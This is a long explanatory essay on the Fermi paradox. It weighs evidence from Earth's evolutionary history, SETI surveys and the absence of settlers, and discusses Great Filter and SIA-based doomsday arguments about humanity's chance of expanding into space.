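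Carl Sagan gave Mayr a different answer. He argued that many separate routes might lead to intelligence, so it could be likely overall even if each route is unlikely. He also argued that if we can generalise from Earth, we should treat it as average, and if we can't, Mayr's argument fails too. But we can generalise from some facts about Earth and not others, depending on whether the selection effect influences them. It doesn't influence the intelligence of crows, for example.

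The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris relies most on convergence, the tendency of evolution to find the same solution repeatedly. The usual example is the eye. Mayr helped to count about 40 separate origins of it and concluded that eyes are not at all improbable. He and Conway Morris therefore agree that when a trait evolves repeatedly, that is evidence that it evolves easily. They disagree about whether human intelligence differs from that of crows only in degree or is something new.

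One candidate for something new is language with a recursive structure, which lets us put sentences inside other sentences without limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe a theory in which this ability appeared suddenly. If it needed a particular combination of genes that were useless separately, it could be extremely improbable. Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argue instead that natural selection built language gradually, as it built the eye, which would make it less dependent on luck. Technology may instead require a combination of good hands, long childhoods, social learning and life on land. Octopuses have excellent arms, but most species live only a year or two and never meet their parents.

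The absence of a second radio-building species on Earth may also be less informative than it seems. If new technological species arose on Earth every 50 million years on average, the chance of a second one appearing within 10,000 years of the first would be only 0.02%. The first species to ask how common intelligence is would therefore nearly always be the only technological species on its planet. It may also prevent rivals from evolving by taking over the places where they could have done so. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction in this way.

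The long wait before us is more informative. If technological species arose every 50 million years on average once there were animals, the chance of seeing none for 500 million years would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. An older industrial civilisation might have left no recognisable trace, but there is no evidence of one. Isolated continents are also informative, because we would exist whatever had happened on them. Australia's mammals evolved in isolation for tens of millions of years before people arrived, and none became notable toolmakers. So clever animals evolve fairly readily from simple ones, but the step from clever animals to technology seems to take at least hundreds of millions of years on average. The same evidence would also fit an average of hundreds of billions of years.

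### One success from a blind search

Shulman and Bostrom were interested in these questions because of the argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it in machines. They object that evolution may have needed enormous luck to succeed. Even if only one planet in 10³⁰ produces an intelligent species, the members of that species will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet.

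Suppose an engineer tried to create intelligence by simulating Earth's history over and over, without guiding it. If each run had probability p of producing intelligence, she would need 1/p runs on average, which is a thousand if p is 10⁻³ and a million billion if p is 10⁻¹⁵. Evolution's one success shows that intelligence is possible, but not how many runs she would need. SIA would favour the smaller number of runs, and SSA would leave the question open.

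Crows and octopuses, which evolved intelligence separately, suggest that an evolutionary search starting with a simple nervous system can produce a clever animal without astronomical luck. An engineer trying to build intelligence would therefore need to worry mainly about the steps before simple nervous systems and those after animals as clever as crows. Many of the earlier steps may not matter to her, since a computer program needs neither a genetic code nor a cell. If the hard steps were the origin of life and the complex cell, intelligence could be extremely rare in the galaxy and still be fairly easy to build.

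## What finding no other civilisation adds

Earth's history is compatible with both a galaxy that produces thousands of intelligent species and one that produces only us. Astronomers have also searched directly for other civilisations for more than sixty years and found none. How much we can learn about p from this depends on what they looked for and how likely they were to find it if it existed.

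### Radio signals, lasers, waste heat and probes

The largest search is Breakthrough Listen, which began in 2015 with a budget of $100 million over ten years. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) describes early radio surveys of 692 and then 1,327 nearby stars. Since 2022 the programme has also analysed signals from the MeerKAT telescopes in South Africa while other astronomers are using the telescopes. This work has produced about 1.2 million usable observations and adds around 29,000 new stars a month.

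The programme's best-known candidate, BLC1, turned up in observations of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, and passed every test the team had at the time. The team then found similar signals when the telescope was pointing elsewhere, and concluded that BLC1 came from human technology.

Other recent radio searches have also found nothing. *The FAST-SETI Milky Way Globular Cluster Survey I* (2025) covered several hundred thousand stars in five dense clusters, though only for about a minute at a time. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) counted about 6.2 million background stars that had happened to be in view during an earlier Breakthrough Listen survey. It concludes that at most 0.001% of star systems within about 8,000 light years have a transmitter that is on most of the time and is roughly 2,500 times as strong as the radar of the former Arecibo telescope. If the same limit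 applied everywhere, a galaxy of 100 billion stars could still have up to a million of these transmitters.

The limits on weaker transmitters cover a much smaller region. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) cites a finding that fewer than 0.1% of star systems within about 160 light years have a transmitter above 10¹³ watts, about half the strength of the Arecibo radar. It notes that such limits apply only to transmitters that are always on and either broadcast in all directions or aim at us.

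Most radio searches look for signals much narrower in frequency than anything nature is known to produce. They could miss a civilisation like ours, because Earth's radio leakage now comes less from a few powerful broadcasters and more from huge numbers of weak transmitters. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) therefore looks for emission spread over many frequencies. But active stars also emit such radio waves, as can a distant galaxy that happens to lie behind a star, so a detection would not by itself point to technology.

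Astronomers have also looked for lasers, in the spectra of stars and with small cameras that watch the whole sky for flashes. Others look for waste heat. A civilisation that surrounded its star with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would have to release the energy as heat, making the system glow in the infrared. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, reports that searches with two infrared satellites found no Dyson spheres, although dust around a star can look much the same. Sandberg and colleagues cite a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found no civilisation using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight.

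The solar system has had much less attention. Ellery thinks alien machines could have mined asteroids here without leaving marks we could distinguish from natural ones. He suggests checking the Moon for unusual isotope ratios, which a nuclear reactor might have left behind.

### How much of the ocean have we searched?

A radio signal could come from any direction, at any frequency, strength and time. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) treats these possibilities as an eight-dimensional space and calculates how much of it several large searches had covered. The fraction was about that of a hot tub's worth of water to all of Earth's oceans. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) converts an earlier estimate by Jill Tarter and colleagues into a volume of seawater, which ranges from 0.07 millilitres if a transmitter lasts for 100 years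 to 2,100 litres if it lasts for 3 billion.

Both estimates are older than the MeerKAT survey, but even a million times more searching would leave nearly all of the ocean unexplored.

These fractions aren't probabilities of detection. A search that covers a tiny fraction of the space may still have covered the part most likely to contain a signal. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) makes this objection to the calculation by Wright and colleagues, which gives every part of the space the same weight even though some parts may have almost no chance of containing a signal.

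### The empty mousetrap

Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 50% chance that she has mice. She sets one trap overnight, which would have a 5% chance of catching a mouse if there were any. The trap is empty the next morning, which lowers the probability that she has mice to only about 49%. If she had set traps in every room for a month, with a 99% chance of catching a mouse if there were any, finding them all empty would have lowered the probability to about 1%.

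The same rule applies to a search for civilisations. Let d be the probability that we would have detected another civilisation by now if a hypothesis were true. Finding nothing multiplies the weight of that hypothesis by 1 − d, so it is strong evidence only against hypotheses for which d is close to 1.

### Civilisations that stay at home

In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Philipp Spahn and Elmar Teufl estimate d for civilisations that send signals but don't travel. They use a Markov model, in which a planet's next move depends only on its current stage. Every habitable planet is in one of four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life, or a "Space Age" in which its inhabitants can send and receive signals between stars. It stays in each stage for a random time, then moves up or falls back.

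We can receive a signal only if it arrives while we are listening, and Spahn and Teufl say we have been listening for about 65 years. We could therefore have heard from a planet 300 light years away only if it was in its Space Age at some time between 365 and 300 years ago. They also assume that we can't detect anything more than 500 light years away. By their figures, about 2.1 million stars lie within that distance.

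In one example, life follows roughly Earth's timetable, one star in five has a habitable planet, and a Space Age lasts 1,000 years on average. Under these assumptions, the chance that a signal would have reached us by now is 23%.

Since most of these inputs are guesses, they then tried 100,000 random combinations. With habitable planets around 60% of stars, the median contact probability was below 0.42. Among the combinations in which planets take about as long as Earth did to reach a Space Age, it was below 0.06. At a contact probability of 0.06, silence multiplies the weight of a hypothesis by 0.94, which hardly changes it. Even at 0.42, silence multiplies the weight by 0.58, a reduction of less than a factor of two.

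The medians understate how informative silence is, though, because the contact probabilities cluster near 0 and near 1. If 60 of 100 scenarios had a contact probability of 0 and the rest had a probability of 1, the median would be 0, yet silence would rule out the other 40. In Spahn and Teufl's model, silence is strong evidence against scenarios with many long-lasting civilisations close to us.

But the model also assumes that we would have noticed any signal from within 500 light years, and real searches fall far short of that. Spahn and Teufl say that we could detect signals like Earth's only from less than 10 light years away, in which case the contact probability is below 0.001. The model's assumption that the average Space Age never lasts longer than 10,000 years has the opposite effect. If civilisations typically transmitted for millions of years, many more of them would overlap with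 us, and silence would be stronger evidence against them.

Even a perfect search out to 500 light years would cover only a small part of the galaxy. Suppose 10,000 civilisations are transmitting, spread evenly among 100 billion stars. The expected number within 500 light years is 0.2, so there is an 81% chance that we would find none.

### Why settlers should already be here

We can detect a signal only if it arrives while we are listening, but settlers could have arrived at any time and stayed. In 1975 Michael Hart argued that if advanced aliens had ever arisen in our galaxy, they would have reached Earth by now. In 1980 Frank Tipler made a similar argument about self-replicating probes, which would fly to another star, build copies of themselves from local materials and send the copies onward. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) reviews the debate that followed.

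The argument depends on how long a civilisation would take to fill the galaxy. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in 10 million years, not counting stops to build copies. Published estimates of the total time range from less than a million to 10 billion years, but most are around 10 million, according to Sandberg and colleagues. Ten million years is about a thousandth of the galaxy's age. If a civilisation had started even 100 million years ago, it would probably have finished long before humans appeared.

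The absence of settlers is therefore evidence about whether other species have *ever* existed, which radio silence can't tell us. But it is evidence only about species that expand. Let q be the probability that an intelligent species, or the machines it builds, goes on to visible expansion, which means spreading beyond its home system on a scale that distant astronomers could detect. The expected number of expanding species in the galaxy is then Npq, and the chance that there are none is

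e^(−Npq).

This probability drops below 5% when Npq exceeds 3. If every intelligent species expands, an empty galaxy rules out an Np above 3 at the 5% level. If one in a hundred expands, the limit is 300, and if one in a million does, it is 3 million. If intelligence is common, whatever explains the silence, whether war, lack of interest or AI, must therefore stop nearly every species from expanding.

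Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler that aliens might have deliberately bypassed the solar system because intelligence was evolving here. This would require every civilisation that could reach us to follow the same policy for a very long time, across distances that take light tens of thousands of years to cross. Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilisations might build machines to hunt down others' probes, but Duncan Forgan found in 2019 that such machines generally wouldn't reduce the number of probes by much.

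A better objection is that expansion may be patchy. Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998 that some colonies send out new ones and others stop, which could leave large empty regions even in a settled galaxy, and we might live in one of them. Later simulations added the possibility that settlers skip unattractive planets. Kipping replies that this matters less for machines, which need raw materials rather than a pleasant climate.

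### Could we have evolved in a settled galaxy?

If settlers take over planets and prevent new species from evolving there, every species that does evolve will find its own planet unsettled. One might conclude that we can learn nothing from an empty galaxy about how common intelligence is, by the same reasoning Carter applied to the origin of life.

Even allowing for the selection effect, our late arrival makes it hard to believe that our galaxy often produces expanding species. Suppose that for the past 5 billion years, galaxies like ours have produced them at an average rate of one every 100 million years. Most galaxies would fill up early in that period, and nearly all the species that found their galaxy empty would have lived before that happened. The chance that a galaxy would still be empty today is e⁻⁵⁰, so we would have to be an extraordinarily late exception.

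The selection effect matters more when expanders are so rare that most galaxies never produce one. Kipping's model depends only on how often a galaxy starts a wave of expansion, how fast the wave travels, and when the first one could begin. If waves could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travel between galaxies at 10% of the speed of light, about one galaxy in a million starting one would be enough to fill half the universe by now. If they travel at near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

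### Aliens we would not see coming

Hanson, Martin and colleagues argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that something like this is happening. The expanders, which they call "grabby" civilisations, spread at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, prevent species like us from arising there, and stop only when they meet each other.

Hanson and colleagues' evidence is that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe. Under the hard-steps model, a planet's chance of producing intelligence rises steeply with the time it stays habitable. Some stars will last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so if their planets are habitable, nearly all intelligent species should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early appearance by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon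 fill the universe, after which no other intelligent species can evolve independently.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates the number of hard steps, n, from the history of life on Earth, with 6 as a middle value. It estimates how often grabby civilisations appear by assuming that we arose at a typical time for such a civilisation to begin. On these figures, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

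To understand why we don't see any expanding civilisations, suppose one starts a billion light years away. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, its light takes a billion years to reach us. The table shows how long after the light its border arrives.

| Speed of expansion, as a share of light speed | Border reaches us after | Time during which we could see it coming |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 billion years | 9 billion years |
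| 50% | 2 billion years | 1 billion years |
| 90% | 1.11 billion years | 110 million years |

We can see a grabby civilisation only after its light reaches us, and no new species can evolve here once its border arrives. If expansion were slow, the gap between the two would be long and many species would see a grabby civilisation in their sky, usually covering an area much larger than the full Moon, whereas if it were fast, most would see nothing. Because we see none, Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilisations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

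In their model, with n at 6, we should expect another intelligent species to have existed in our galaxy before now only if non-expanding species outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one, which means that q is below one in 10,000. Even if non-expanding species last for a million years, we should expect one to be active now only if the ratio exceeds ten million to one.

### Doubts about grabby civilisations

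Seeing no other civilisation doesn't support the grabby model over its rivals, because we would also see none if nobody had ever expanded. Support for the model has to come from how early we appeared, which seems surprising only under assumptions that many people reject. Mills and colleagues, for example, deny that we need hard steps to explain human evolution. Without them, the chance of intelligence would not rise so steeply with time.

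The date of our appearance is also much less surprising if planets around small, long-lived stars can't support intelligent life. If no planet stays habitable for more than about 10 billion years, we would be among roughly the first 10% of intelligent species to appear, even with six hard steps. That is early, but hardly early enough to need aliens as an explanation. Hanson and colleagues reply that setting such a strict limit means assuming that intelligence can evolve only on planets much like ours.

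Another doubtful assumption is that we can use the date we appeared to estimate when grabby civilisations begin, although we aren't grabby and may never be. Hanson and colleagues compare this to estimating a planet's gravity from how high you feel you could jump, without jumping. The estimate works only if we have a realistic chance of becoming grabby, and we don't know whether we do.

Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space without using enough energy for us to notice. Hanson and colleagues consider a similar possibility, in which grabby regions look only slightly different from empty ones. In that case, we couldn't infer from our empty sky how fast those regions expand, but astronomers might be able to find their faint circular borders.

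Kipping and Lewis object that a nearly full universe conflicts with the principle that our surroundings are typical. This would be a serious problem if 99% of space were full, but if only 40–50% is full, an empty region like ours is ordinary.

### From 52% to 99.6%

Before counting the silence as evidence, Sandberg and colleagues put the probability that we are alone in the galaxy now at 52%. They then applied Bayes' theorem to four versions of what we have failed to find:

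| What we have failed to find | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing taken into account | 52% | 38% |
| A civilisation around any of 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| A civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| A galaxy-wide civilisation in any of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Settlers in our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Finding no civilisation in the sample of 1,000 stars makes little difference because the sample is such a small part of the galaxy. If a million civilisations were spread among 300 billion stars, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all 99.7% of the time. The estimate that we could detect radio emissions like ours from 60 light years away is generous compared with Spahn and Teufl's estimate of 10 light years.

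The 66% depends mostly on Sandberg and colleagues' assumption that there is only a 50% chance galaxy-wide civilisations are technologically possible. Because of this assumption, finding none can at most halve the weight of a hypothesis, however many galaxies astronomers survey. Halving the weight of every scenario in which other civilisations exist would raise the probability that we are alone from 52% to 68%, so 66% is already close to the maximum.

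The settlement update is so strong because it counts every civilisation that has ever existed in the galaxy, which may outnumber those alive today by thousands to one. The calculation in effect sets q to 1, meaning that every civilisation is able and wants to settle the galaxy. If that were right, even one civilisation at a time would be far too many to fit with our finding none.

We can roughly estimate how much this matters by starting from the 45% chance that Np is below 1, which their distributions give for a billion habitable planets, and treating the lack of settlers as ordinary evidence.

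| Probability that a species expands (q) | Probability that Np is below 1, given no settlers |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94% |
| 1 in a million | 71% |
| 1 in a billion | about 45% |

The result stays high even when only one species in 10,000 expands, because Np is often in the millions when life starts easily. The result falls sharply only if expansion is extremely rare.

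We might also fail to recognise settlers. Sandberg and colleagues allow for this by including a probability that our searches fail systematically, so that we would find nothing whether or not anyone was there. If that probability is 10%, every hypothesis keeps at least a tenth of its weight, and the 99.6% falls to about 92%. Someone who gives more weight to hidden probes or a deliberate policy of avoiding us should lower the 92% further.

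### The neighbours we could have missed

The evidence is strongest against neighbours that spread quickly and conspicuously, and much weaker against the rest:

| Possible neighbour | What the evidence implies |
|---|---|
| A civilisation using most of the starlight in one of the 100,000 surveyed galaxies | Excluded |
| Settlers who fill the galaxy and take over habitable planets | Very unlikely, unless they started recently or left us in a gap |
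| A powerful transmitter that is always on and reaches us | At most about one star system in 100,000 within 8,000 light years |
| A civilisation like ours 100 light years away | Open |
| A civilisation that died out before we began listening | Open, if it never expanded |
| Small, inactive probes in the solar system | Open, because hardly anyone has looked |
| Fast expanders in distant galaxies | Open, because their light may not have arrived |

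Some civilisations may also be hiding. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that conspicuous species might attract attackers and die out, leaving mainly discreet ones. Even species that had never met an attacker might keep quiet for fear of one. This could explain a lack of radio signals in a crowded galaxy, but attackers able to destroy conspicuous species across the galaxy would need to travel widely without leaving traces we could recognise.

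If settlers would have reached us and we would have recognised them, then Npq is probably no more than about 3. That could be because intelligent species are rare or because they almost never expand, and we can't tell which just from having found no settlers.

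## What an empty galaxy says about our chance of survival

An empty galaxy could result from a small p or a small q. The difference matters a great deal to us because we are already an intelligent species but have not yet expanded.

Suppose thousands of runners start a mountain race each year and nobody has ever finished it. A runner who reaches the hut at the halfway point asks the warden how many people get that far. If nearly everyone does, then nearly everyone must fail in the second half, and she should worry. If she is the first to get there, the first half alone explains why nobody has finished. Nobody has tried the second half, so it might be easy or just as hard.

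### Easy past, bleak future

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) considers the path from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the universe. Biologists had plausible accounts of how life began, how cells became complex and how large brains evolved, and none of these steps seemed especially improbable. Technological optimists had plausible reasons to think our descendants would settle other stars. If both groups were right, somebody should have settled our part of the galaxy long ago. Nobody appears to have done so, so at least one group is wrong.

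In symbols, if Npq is no more than about 3, then

q ≤ 3 ÷ (Np).

With a billion habitable planets, q can be at most 3 in a million if p is one in a thousand, and at most 0.3% if p is one in a million. If p is one in a billion, the upper bound is 3, which doesn't limit q because a probability can't exceed 1. Hanson concluded that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the bleaker our future probably is.

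A low q need not mean extinction, because a species might survive and stay at home. In *The Great Filter*, a conference review, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) point out that if our energy use kept growing by 2.6% a year, it would start to heat the planet directly by about 2250. Perhaps the civilisations that last are those whose energy use levels off, and so they never become visible. Hanson doubts that this could explain much of the filter. If even a few members of a species want to leave and nobody stops them, their descendants will fill the available space, so keeping everyone at home would take something like a strong world government.

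Extinction can explain an empty galaxy only if it destroys nearly every advanced species. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, notes that asteroids would destroy some species and miss others, and the survivors could go on to fill the galaxy. A collapse like Rome's would only delay a species, which could recover from a thousand of them and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. He thinks the most likely late filter is a technology that nearly every advanced species discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster.

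### How much the silence should worry us

Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the Fermi paradox gives us no good reason to be pessimistic about human survival. Whether they are right depends on what we thought about p before we looked at the sky.

Suppose that q is either high or practically zero, with equal probability, and that this has nothing to do with p. Let w be our initial probability that intelligence is so rare that we shouldn't expect another species in the galaxy. The silence rules out the combination of common intelligence and high q, which had a probability of (1 − w)/2. A high q remains possible only if intelligence is rare, and that combination had a probability of w/2. The probability that q is high therefore falls from 1/2 to

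(w/2) ÷ [1 − (1 − w)/2] = w ÷ (1 + w).

| Initial probability that intelligence is rare (w) | Probability that q is high, given the silence |
|---|---|
| 99% | 50% |
| 45% | 31% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% |

The 45% is the chance that Np is below 1 under the 2018 distributions, assuming a billion habitable planets. A drop from 50% to 31% is bad news, though far from a prediction of doom, so "unfounded" is a little strong. Only someone already confident that intelligence is common should conclude from the silence that we will almost certainly fail to expand.

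### Why Bostrom hopes Mars is dead

Anything that makes intelligence look common lowers w. This is why Bostrom hopes that space probes will find nothing alive on Mars. If life had started independently on two planets of the same solar system, it must have started millions of times across the galaxy, and the origin of life could hardly be the filter. Fossils of something like a trilobite would be worse news, because the steps from bacteria to animals could hardly be the filter either. Bostrom writes that the remains of a vertebrate would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover".

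The second origin of life has to be independent. Hanson made this point in 1996, when researchers reported possible traces of ancient life on Mars. If life started on either Earth or Mars and travelled to the other, we would learn little about how easily it starts.

Hanson thinks radio signals from another species would be bad news, and worse the closer their source, because they would show that many species reach our stage. Wilman and colleagues think that finding plenty of alien technology would be encouraging, because it would suggest that the filter is behind us. Either could be right, depending on how long the senders have been transmitting. Finding a species that built its first transmitter a century ago would raise our estimate of p but not of q. Finding one that has been transmitting for a million years would show that technological civilisations can survive, though it would also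 suggest that they tend not to spread through the galaxy.

Wilman and colleagues also say that finding many living planets but no technology would be evidence of a late filter. The evidence would be weak, because we would see the same thing if microbes were common but complex cells almost never evolved, a step our ancestors passed long ago.

### Verendel and Häggström's three priors

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested the Hanson–Bostrom claim with Bayes' theorem. They split p into two factors. One is r, the probability that a suitable planet develops simple life, and the other is s, the probability that a planet with simple life goes on to produce a civilisation like ours. So p = rs, and the probability that none of N planets produces an expanding civilisation is

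(1 − rsq)ᴺ.

Finding simple life on one planet would multiply this by r, and finding a civilisation at our level would multiply it by rs. Verendel and Häggström then asked how each discovery would change the average value of q.

They tried three priors. In the first, r, s and q are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In the second, they are independent and log-uniform between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1. In the third, they are log-uniform over the same range but always equal to one another. The third prior reflects the idea that a universe might be generally good or generally bad at producing complexity, so one difficult step would be a sign that the others are difficult too.

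Verendel and Häggström count planets in the whole observable universe and suggest that N may be around 10²². With that N, their formulas give roughly these averages for q:

| Prior | Silence only | Silence and simple life on one planet | Silence and a civilisation like ours on one planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 4% | 2% | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Independent, log-uniform | 0.42% | 0.35% | 7 × 10⁻²² |
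| Always equal, log-uniform | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Bostrom's claim holds for the first two priors but fails for the third, where discovering life raises our expectation of q. Verendel and Häggström consider the third prior too extreme to be a good choice, but they show that loosening it slightly, so that every combination of r, s and q is possible, does not change the direction of the result.

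Under the independent log-uniform prior, finding microbes lowers the average q by less than a fifth, because the step from microbes to people could still be the hard one. Finding a civilisation like ours rules out that possibility, and q collapses. Under the third prior, such discoveries raise q, but it remains extremely low. All three probabilities are equal and their product must be tiny, so each must be below about one in 20 million.

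Verendel and Häggström leave out the observation that Earth produced a civilisation. They follow Bostrom, who reasons as Carter did that our existence is no evidence about p, but they acknowledge that the question is unsettled. If we treated Earth as a planet named in advance, its success would have a likelihood of rs, the same as the alien civilisation in the last column, and that column would describe our actual situation.

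### Two filters that predict the same silence

Let N be a billion again, and compare two explanations of the empty galaxy:

- With an early filter, p is 10⁻⁹ and q is 0.5. We should expect about one intelligent species, with an even chance of expanding.
- With a late filter, p is 10⁻³ and q is 5 × 10⁻⁷. We should expect about a million intelligent species, each with a one in two million chance of expanding.

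In both cases Npq is 0.5, so the probability of finding no expanders is e^(−0.5), or 61%. No survey of the galaxy for expanding civilisations could tell the two apart. If we thought them equally likely before, we still should, and our own chance of expanding is

½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.0000005 ≈ 25%.

Under SIA, which favours hypotheses with more observers like us, the late filter wins by a million to one, because it puts a million times as many species at our stage. The early filter keeps a probability of about one in a million, and our chance of expanding becomes

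0.000001 × 0.5 + 0.999999 × 0.0000005 ≈ 0.000001,

or one in a million. Nothing in the sky has changed. The whole drop from 25% comes from the choice of SIA.

### Grace's argument and Hanson's reaction

Katja Grace published this argument in March 2010 in *SIA doomsday*, which compares three small worlds, each with three planets. The filter comes before life in the first world, between life and intelligence in the second, and between intelligence and the settlement of space in the third. One planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, and all three do in the third. Of the five planets at our stage, three are in the world with the late filter, so under SIA that world has a probability of 3/5 instead of 1/3.

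With realistic numbers the shift is far larger. Mark Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a reply based on interviews with Carl Shulman, quotes an example from Grace's thesis. Suppose we thought there was a one in a billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead of us, and that otherwise at most one power of ten does. Grace says that SIA would still make us fairly confident that the future filter is large. If the whole filter is 22 powers of ten, "half ahead" means that p and q are both 10⁻¹¹. The alternative needs a p of 10⁻²¹ or less, so SIA favours a large future filter by at least ten billion to one. Multiplying that by the initial one in a billion gives odds of at least 10 to 1 in its favour.

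Hanson had adopted SIA partly because it blocks the doomsday argument, the claim that we should expect humanity to end fairly soon because otherwise we would be unusually early humans. In *Very Bad News*, he accepted that Grace had used SIA to make a new argument for doom. He wrote that he was drastically raising his estimate of the risk to humanity and was now far more eager to improve refuges where some people could survive a catastrophe.

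Later in 2010, Grace extended the argument to other principles in her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*. She found that FNC, in which we ask how probable it is that anyone has our exact memories, reliably makes a large future filter more likely, as SIA does. The result under SSA depends on the reference class. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, Grace explains that if the class includes people who live after humanity has survived its coming dangers, SSA favours large filters between us and them, which is essentially the doomsday argument again. If the class includes creatures at earlier stages than ours, SSA favours small filters between them and us, because large ones would make creatures at our stage a smaller share of the class.

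Grace goes too far in concluding that we should expect larger future filters as long as we think something like one of these three principles is right. If the reference class contains only species at our stage, SSA leaves the early and late filters in our example equally likely. FIC, the method Brewer and colleagues proposed much later, also does this if we apply it to the same species.

### Objections from within SIA

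Some critics accept SIA for the sake of argument but deny that it implies doom. One objection is that we know far more about ourselves than our stage of development. We also know the shape of Earth's continents and the history of its species, which no other planet within reach shares. There is exactly one such planet within reach whether the filter is early or late, so the number of other civilisations seems irrelevant.

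The writer who made this objection later withdrew it in *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*. The mistake was to assume under both hypotheses that Earth had produced us. Suppose Earth is one of four planets, and life arises on only one of them if the filter is early but on all four if it is late. The probability that life arises on Earth is then 1/4 with an early filter and 1 with a late one, so our existence favours the late filter by 4 to 1.

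Stuart Armstrong at first saw no flaw in Grace's model, but he changed his mind in *SIA won't doom you*. He showed that if the worlds with early filters have enough extra planets, they contain as many civilisations at our stage as the worlds with late filters, so SIA favours neither. Grace replied that SIA still favours late filters among worlds of any given size. This reply seems right for our example. A galaxy with an early filter would need a million times as many habitable planets to cancel odds of a million to one, and there is no reason for the number of planets to depend on where the filter lies.

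Armstrong also pointed out that SIA counts civilisations that exist at about the same date as ours, so a high count need not mean that earlier ones failed. Perhaps life everywhere took billions of years to start, many species have just reached our stage together, and nothing will stop them. SIA favours that hypothesis too. One reader answered that it would be a strange coincidence if the number of civilisations had risen sharply just before our time. If there were already many a million years ago, the empty sky suggests that they failed to expand. Armstrong expected that working through reasonable priors would show that SIA raises the chance of doom only slightly.

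### What a survey can undo

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2022) works through a wide range of priors. In its model, species at our stage appear at random across the universe at a rate γ. A fraction q of them expand in all directions at speed v, given as a share of the speed of light, and occupy every galaxy they reach.

A species like ours can appear today only in space that nobody has occupied. The number of such species is therefore proportional to the rate at which they appear, multiplied by the share of space that is still empty:

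γ × e^(−γqv³s).

Here s is a fixed number that reflects the history of planet formation, and v is cubed because an expanding civilisation fills a sphere. Under SIA, we multiply our prior by this number of species. Olson and Ord use a log-uniform prior for γ, which is proportional to 1/γ and so cancels the first γ. Adding up over all values of γ then leaves

1 ÷ (qv³s).

So SIA divides our prior for q by q, and our prior for v by v³. This multiplies the odds of a q of 5 × 10⁻⁷ against a q of 0.5 by a million, as in the example with two filters.

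The same rule applies separately to each part of q. Suppose we think a species at our stage is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of surviving until it can expand. SIA makes the lower figure nine times as likely as the higher one, so the average chance of survival falls from 50% to 18%. That is grim, but far higher than one in a million. SIA leads to near-certain doom only if our prior already gave some real weight to extremely low values of q.

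The rule covers only dangers that every species at our stage must face. An empty galaxy would not be evidence of a danger unique to Earth.

Olson and Ord also ask what happens if astronomers survey the galaxies and find no expanding civilisations. They imagine someone who starts out thinking that maximum expansion speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 times the speed of light are equally likely. The rule for v favours the lower speed by 9³, or 729, to 1, which makes it 99.9% likely. If a good survey of 30% of the sky then finds nobody, that probability falls to 73%. If a perfect survey of the whole sky found nobody, the probability would return to 50%.

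Such a survey removes the pessimism about expansion speed because slow expanders are easier to see before they arrive. If expansion were slow and civilisations were as common as SIA suggests, we should see many of them, so finding none is evidence against slow expansion.

The survey doesn't help us estimate q. If q is a million times lower and γ is a million times higher, the number of expanding civilisations stays the same, and so does the chance of seeing one. Even discovering several expanding civilisations would leave the SIA estimate of q unchanged in this model. A survey can therefore remove only the part of the pessimism that matters less for our survival.

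### More simulated people than real ones

Xu replies that Grace's argument doesn't apply SIA fully. An expanding civilisation might run detailed computer simulations of earlier history, including people with experiences like ours. Under SIA, those simulated people would count as observers in our situation.

Xu supposes that such a civilisation creates a trillion times as many simulated people like us, per galaxy, as there would be real people in a galaxy full of species that fail to expand. SIA then favours expansion with simulations over Grace's late filter by a trillion to one. Even if we gave simulated people only a one in a million chance of having experiences, SIA would still favour expansion with simulations by a million to one.

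On this view, SIA implies that we are probably simulated and that at least some civilisations expand. SIA gives no strong reason to expect a late filter for species outside the simulations. That is little reassurance, because if we are simulated, our future depends far more on whoever runs the simulation than on q.

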